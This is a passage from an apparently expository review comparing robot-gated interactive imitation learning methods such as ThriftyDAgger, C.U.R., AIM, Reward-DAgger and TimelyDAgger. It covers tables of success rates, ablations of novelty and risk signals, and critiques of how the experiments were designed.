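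Another possible reason is that the same amount of supervisor time can yield different amounts of training data. A reset takes five steps of a supervisor's time and yields no labels. C.U.R. gives resets the highest priority after the first 2,500 steps of this task, and training with it required more resets than training with other rules. Under the random rule, more dropped cubes may have been left waiting while supervisors steered robots.

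The count of successes also favors faster policies, because a robot that finishes early can start again. The order is different in the last column of the table, which gives the share of successes among attempts that ended in a success or a drop. The policy trained with uncertainty and goal risk had the highest share, slightly ahead of C.U.R. and random. However, this measure excludes attempts in which the robot held the cube without making progress.

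On the other two tasks, the policies came much closer to the supervisor:

| Rule used in training | Humanoid: successes | Four-legged robot: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 618 | 257 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 |
| Random | 746 | 207 |
| Supervisor program | 894 | 293 |

C.U.R. beat random selection on both robots, but its lead on the humanoid was smaller than the standard deviation across the random-selection runs (41). Random selection also did better on the humanoid than uncertainty alone. Choosing states carefully gave a sizeable advantage only on the four-legged robot, and uncertainty alone was enough to get it.

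During training, when supervisors could step in, C.U.R. had more successes than every baseline on all three tasks, including the hand task. A rule can evidently be good at getting robots rescued without collecting the most useful training data.

### What the C.U.R. ablations add

C.U.R.'s risk signal predicts accidents rather than missed goals. Hoque and colleagues also tested C.U.R. with parts removed, again running each version three times. On all three tasks, the complete method had more successes during training than any reduced version. It also had a higher return on human effort, except during an early stretch of the hand task.

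This is some support for pairing uncertainty with a risk signal, but the reduced versions also lacked C.U.R.'s initial period without resets. The comparison that isolates risk is C.U.R. without that period against the same version without risk, whereas the paper's conclusion is about the complete method. The ablations also measure success with help available, which can differ from what the robot has learned, as the hand task shows.

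In three trials of the block-pushing task on real robots, C.U.R. narrowly outperformed uncertainty alone, random and behaviour cloning on every measure. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the probability of a violation is harder to learn from images, which would leave C.U.R. little better than uncertainty alone. They did not run the version with goal risk on these robots or test the trained policies without help.

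### Equal numbers of labels

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* fixes the problem of unequal data. It compares its own gate, AIM, which predicts disagreement with the supervisor, with EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger. Each robot-gated method could use up to 2,000 supervisor actions. The supervisor was a trained program, and each method had five training runs. The results are averages over the best checkpoint from each run, tested on 50 attempts:

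| Method | Driving: success | Driving: supervisor actions | Grid world: success | Grid world: supervisor actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 33% | 2,000 | 1% | 2,000 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 2,000 | 38% | 2,000 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 2,000 | 42% | 2,000 |
| AIM | 82% | 1,900 | 63% | 400 |
| Supervisor program | 84% | Not applicable | 78% | Not applicable |

With equal numbers of labels, ThriftyDAgger showed no clear advantage over EnsembleDAgger, scoring two points lower in driving and four points higher in the grid world. Based on the spread between runs, the 95% intervals for these differences are roughly −13 to 9 points in driving and −11 to 19 points in the grid world. The results therefore rule out a very large advantage in driving, but not a moderate one in either task.

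The driving figures for EnsembleDAgger also look inconsistent. Its cars completed 54% of the route on average, yet 60% of them reached the destination. A car that arrives has completed essentially the whole route, so the average should be at least about 60%. ThriftyDAgger's cars completed 73% of the route, and it was clearly ahead on that measure.

According to the settings in the appendix, this version of ThriftyDAgger kept its risk signal on both tasks, but in a weak form. The shares were 5% for novelty and 1% for risk, so at most about a sixth of the selected states could have been selected for risk alone.

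For driving, the appendix also lists a discount factor of 0.99 instead of the original 0.9999. On a long drive, the lower value makes the risk estimate depend mostly on the distance to the destination, so the weak result may be due more to this setting than to the risk signal itself.

AIM's lead over both rivals is large, and in the grid world it needed a fifth of the labels. But the researchers were testing their own method, and the supervisor was a program that suited it. During the first two episodes, the program intervened whenever the robot's action differed enough from its own, which is exactly what AIM learns to predict. The researchers acknowledge that the paper includes no experiments with people.

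### Four tasks on a real arm

The most recent comparison does use a person. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger and their own Reward-DAgger on a real arm controlled by a large pretrained policy. Each method had two rounds of training with 1,500 supervisor actions per round, so the amount of data was again equal. They tested each policy alone in 20 trials per task:

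| Task | Before | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger | Reward-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 65% | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| Take a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket | 75% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Successes in all 80 trials | 39 | 42 | 44 | 51 |

Each trial is worth five percentage points, so ThriftyDAgger's fall from 65% to 55% in block stacking is a difference of two trials. Over all four tasks, it gained three successes, which could easily be chance. Diff-DAgger, which uses one signal, gained five, so these results don't show an advantage from ThriftyDAgger's two signals. Even the nine-trial gap between Reward-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger is uncertain, since chance in the test trials alone gives an interval of about −3 to 25 percentage points.

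Li and colleagues found that ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often requested help during runs that were going well, especially in early rounds. Their published scores make it possible to estimate how often. For each policy they give a return on human effort, which for 20 trials works out as:

return = successes with help / (20 + trials with a request)

In these tests, an annotator judged whether a person could still have rescued the task when the request for help came, but nobody took over. After two rounds of block stacking, ThriftyDAgger's return was 0.513, which is possible only with 20 successes and 19 requests. The policy completed 11 of the 20 trials by itself, so at least ten of those 11 must have included a request. The same calculation for all four tasks gives requests in 62 of 80 trials, including at least 26 of the 42 that the policy completed by itself. Reward-DAgger requested help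 in 39 trials, including at least ten of the 51 that its policy completed by itself.

Such false alarms were unusually wasteful in this experiment because it did not use ThriftyDAgger's exit criterion, so the person kept control until the end of the episode. One needless request could use up hundreds of the 1,500 actions on things the robot could already do.

False alarms from a per-step threshold also add up over a long episode. The arm replanned every eight actions, or about 112 times in a 900-step episode. If a gate checked once per plan and wrongly flagged 1% of plans at random, it would interrupt about two-thirds of the episodes. In practice, false alarms come in clusters, which would lower this figure, but a modest request rate can still affect most attempts.

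In simulation, Li and colleagues gave each method three rounds of 3,000 supervisor actions and averaged the results over three training runs. Reward-DAgger's final policies were best on two of four household tasks and competitive on the other two.

Its gate was also the most accurate failure detector in the test described earlier, but that test put ThriftyDAgger at a disadvantage. The recorded attempts came from the original policy, while ThriftyDAgger's ensemble and Q-function came from the end of its three training rounds. The extra training data was an advantage, but the Q-function had learned how likely a later, probably better policy was to succeed, and the ensemble had already trained on corrections for situations that the original policy could not handle. Both could lead ThriftyDAgger to rate the original policy's failures as safe.

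### Monitors with one signal removed

Research on runtime monitors, which watch a policy and raise an alarm, has produced cleaner ablations. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, built one that looks ahead. A learned model imagines 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and the monitor runs two tests on them:

- The novelty test measures how far the imagined states are from the nearest states in the demonstrations.
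- The failure test uses a classifier trained on past interventions. It treats the moments just before a person stepped in as failures, so it learns what worries that person and doesn't need examples of finished failures.

The robot asks for help if either test raises an alarm. Liu and colleagues removed each test in turn on two simulated tasks, nut assembly and threading, keeping the trained policy the same so that any difference came from the monitor. With help available, the success rate was higher with both tests than with either alone. In their examples, the novelty test caught large departures from the demonstrations and the failure test caught small errors at bottlenecks, as ThriftyDAgger's design assumes.

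This ablation kept the policy fixed, so it can't show whether the second signal improves learning. The full monitor may also have prevented more failures simply because it triggered more requests for help.

Liu and colleagues also compared their monitor with ThriftyDAgger over three rounds of training, keeping the number of interventions similar. These are the success rates with help available in the third round:

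| Task | ThriftyDAgger | Liu and colleagues' monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 88.1% | 100.0% |
| Threading (simulated) | 77.5% | 98.7% |
| Packing coffee pods (real) | 57.5% | 92.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 70.0% | 82.9% |

Both methods pair novelty with a prediction of failure, so the gap between them must come from how they estimate these signals or from other parts of the design. Liu and colleagues noticed that ThriftyDAgger's estimated chance of success tended to rise as the robot progressed through the task. With a fixed threshold, ThriftyDAgger therefore asked for help too often at the start and too rarely near the end. In a task like peg insertion, it would miss the final bottleneck, where the risk signal should be most useful.

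Their own monitor required extra work from a person, who had to watch the whole first round to provide examples of interventions. Each task had only one such person, so the classifier may have learned that person's habits.

### Do the two signals catch different problems?

A follow-up by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, gives numbers for each signal. Their system, Sirius-Fleet, uses similar novelty and failure tests for robots that perform many household tasks. A person watched the robot and stepped in when necessary, and the researchers then measured how well each test's alarms overlapped with those interventions. The last column below is a calculation of what an "either" rule would catch if the two tests erred independently:

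| Task | Novelty only | Failure only | Both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a coffee mug | 85.1% | 87.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Move an object from counter to cabinet | 43.1% | 56.2% | 73.7% | 75.1% |
| Turn off a microwave | 54.9% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| Turn off a tap | 11.3% | 38.8% | 45.0% | 45.7% |
| Open a double door | 42.8% | 63.3% | 78.4% | 79.0% |

The combined results are within three points of the calculation on every task. The combination caught many more interventions than the stronger test alone, which would not have happened if both tests had caught the same ones. Each test therefore seems to supply information that the other lacks.

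The close match also suggests that the measure is the share of the person's interventions that the tests caught, with no penalty for false alarms. Adding a second test can never lower a score measured this way. The table is therefore good evidence that the signals are complementary, but it does not show whether catching more interventions is worth the extra requests. As in the earlier study, the researchers did not train separate policies with each signal.

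Römer and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, which accounts for false alarms. Averaged over FIPER's five tasks, it was 67% with novelty alone, 74% with action uncertainty alone and 78% with both. The combined alarm came later, after 30% of the maximum episode length, compared with 18% for novelty and 25% for action uncertainty. Neither score estimates the chance of reaching the goal, so these results support ThriftyDAgger's combination of novelty and risk only indirectly.

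Newer gates still combine signals. *AutoIntervene* (2026) scores how familiar the camera images are and how risky the robot's planned actions look, and uses both scores to decide when to hand control to the human and when to hand it back. It then retrains the policy on the interventions. Its "action risk" score rates the planned actions given what the robot sees, and is not the probability of missing the goal.

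### The moment of takeover

A later experiment suggests that ablations of ThriftyDAgger may also have changed when the supervisor took over. In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to open a drawer and grasp an object that lay in an unfamiliar position. A program took over at one of six fixed times and finished the task. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the policy on each set of corrections, keeping the number of supervisor actions equal across sets.

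The trained policy succeeded in 42% of trials when the program took over immediately, and in 78% when the program took over at step 80. An early takeover uses much of the budget on opening the drawer, which the robot can already do. A very late takeover can miss part of the behaviour the robot needs to learn.

This 36-point difference is larger than the 24-point gap between ThriftyDAgger and its ablations in peg insertion. Removing a signal from a gate changes which attempts get help and when the help begins. A second signal could therefore be valuable mainly because it improves the timing of some requests, and a gate that detects more failures could lose that advantage by requesting help at worse times.

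TimelyDAgger uses a single novelty signal, measured inside a vision-language-action model where the vision and language part passes its features to the part that generates actions. After each intervention, it adjusts the threshold to make the next request come earlier if the supervisor first had to undo the robot's last movement, or later if the robot would have acted much as the supervisor did.

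Zhao and colleagues compared TimelyDAgger with Diff-DAgger, behaviour cloning and a rule that called the supervisor only after a failure, in 15 combinations of task and model, giving each method the same number of supervisor actions. TimelyDAgger produced the best policy in 13 of the 15 and had an average success rate of 70%, compared with 52% for Diff-DAgger, 49% for behaviour cloning and 47% for the failure-triggered rule.

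A well-timed novelty signal can therefore be enough for large gains, at least in tests that favour novelty detection. In every task, the researchers changed an object or its position, so the robot struggled where its observations had become unfamiliar. A novelty signal might miss failures in familiar situations, such as when a policy jams a ring on a cylinder it has seen in every demonstration. The experiments included neither ThriftyDAgger nor any estimate of the chance of success, so they don't show what a risk signal would have added.
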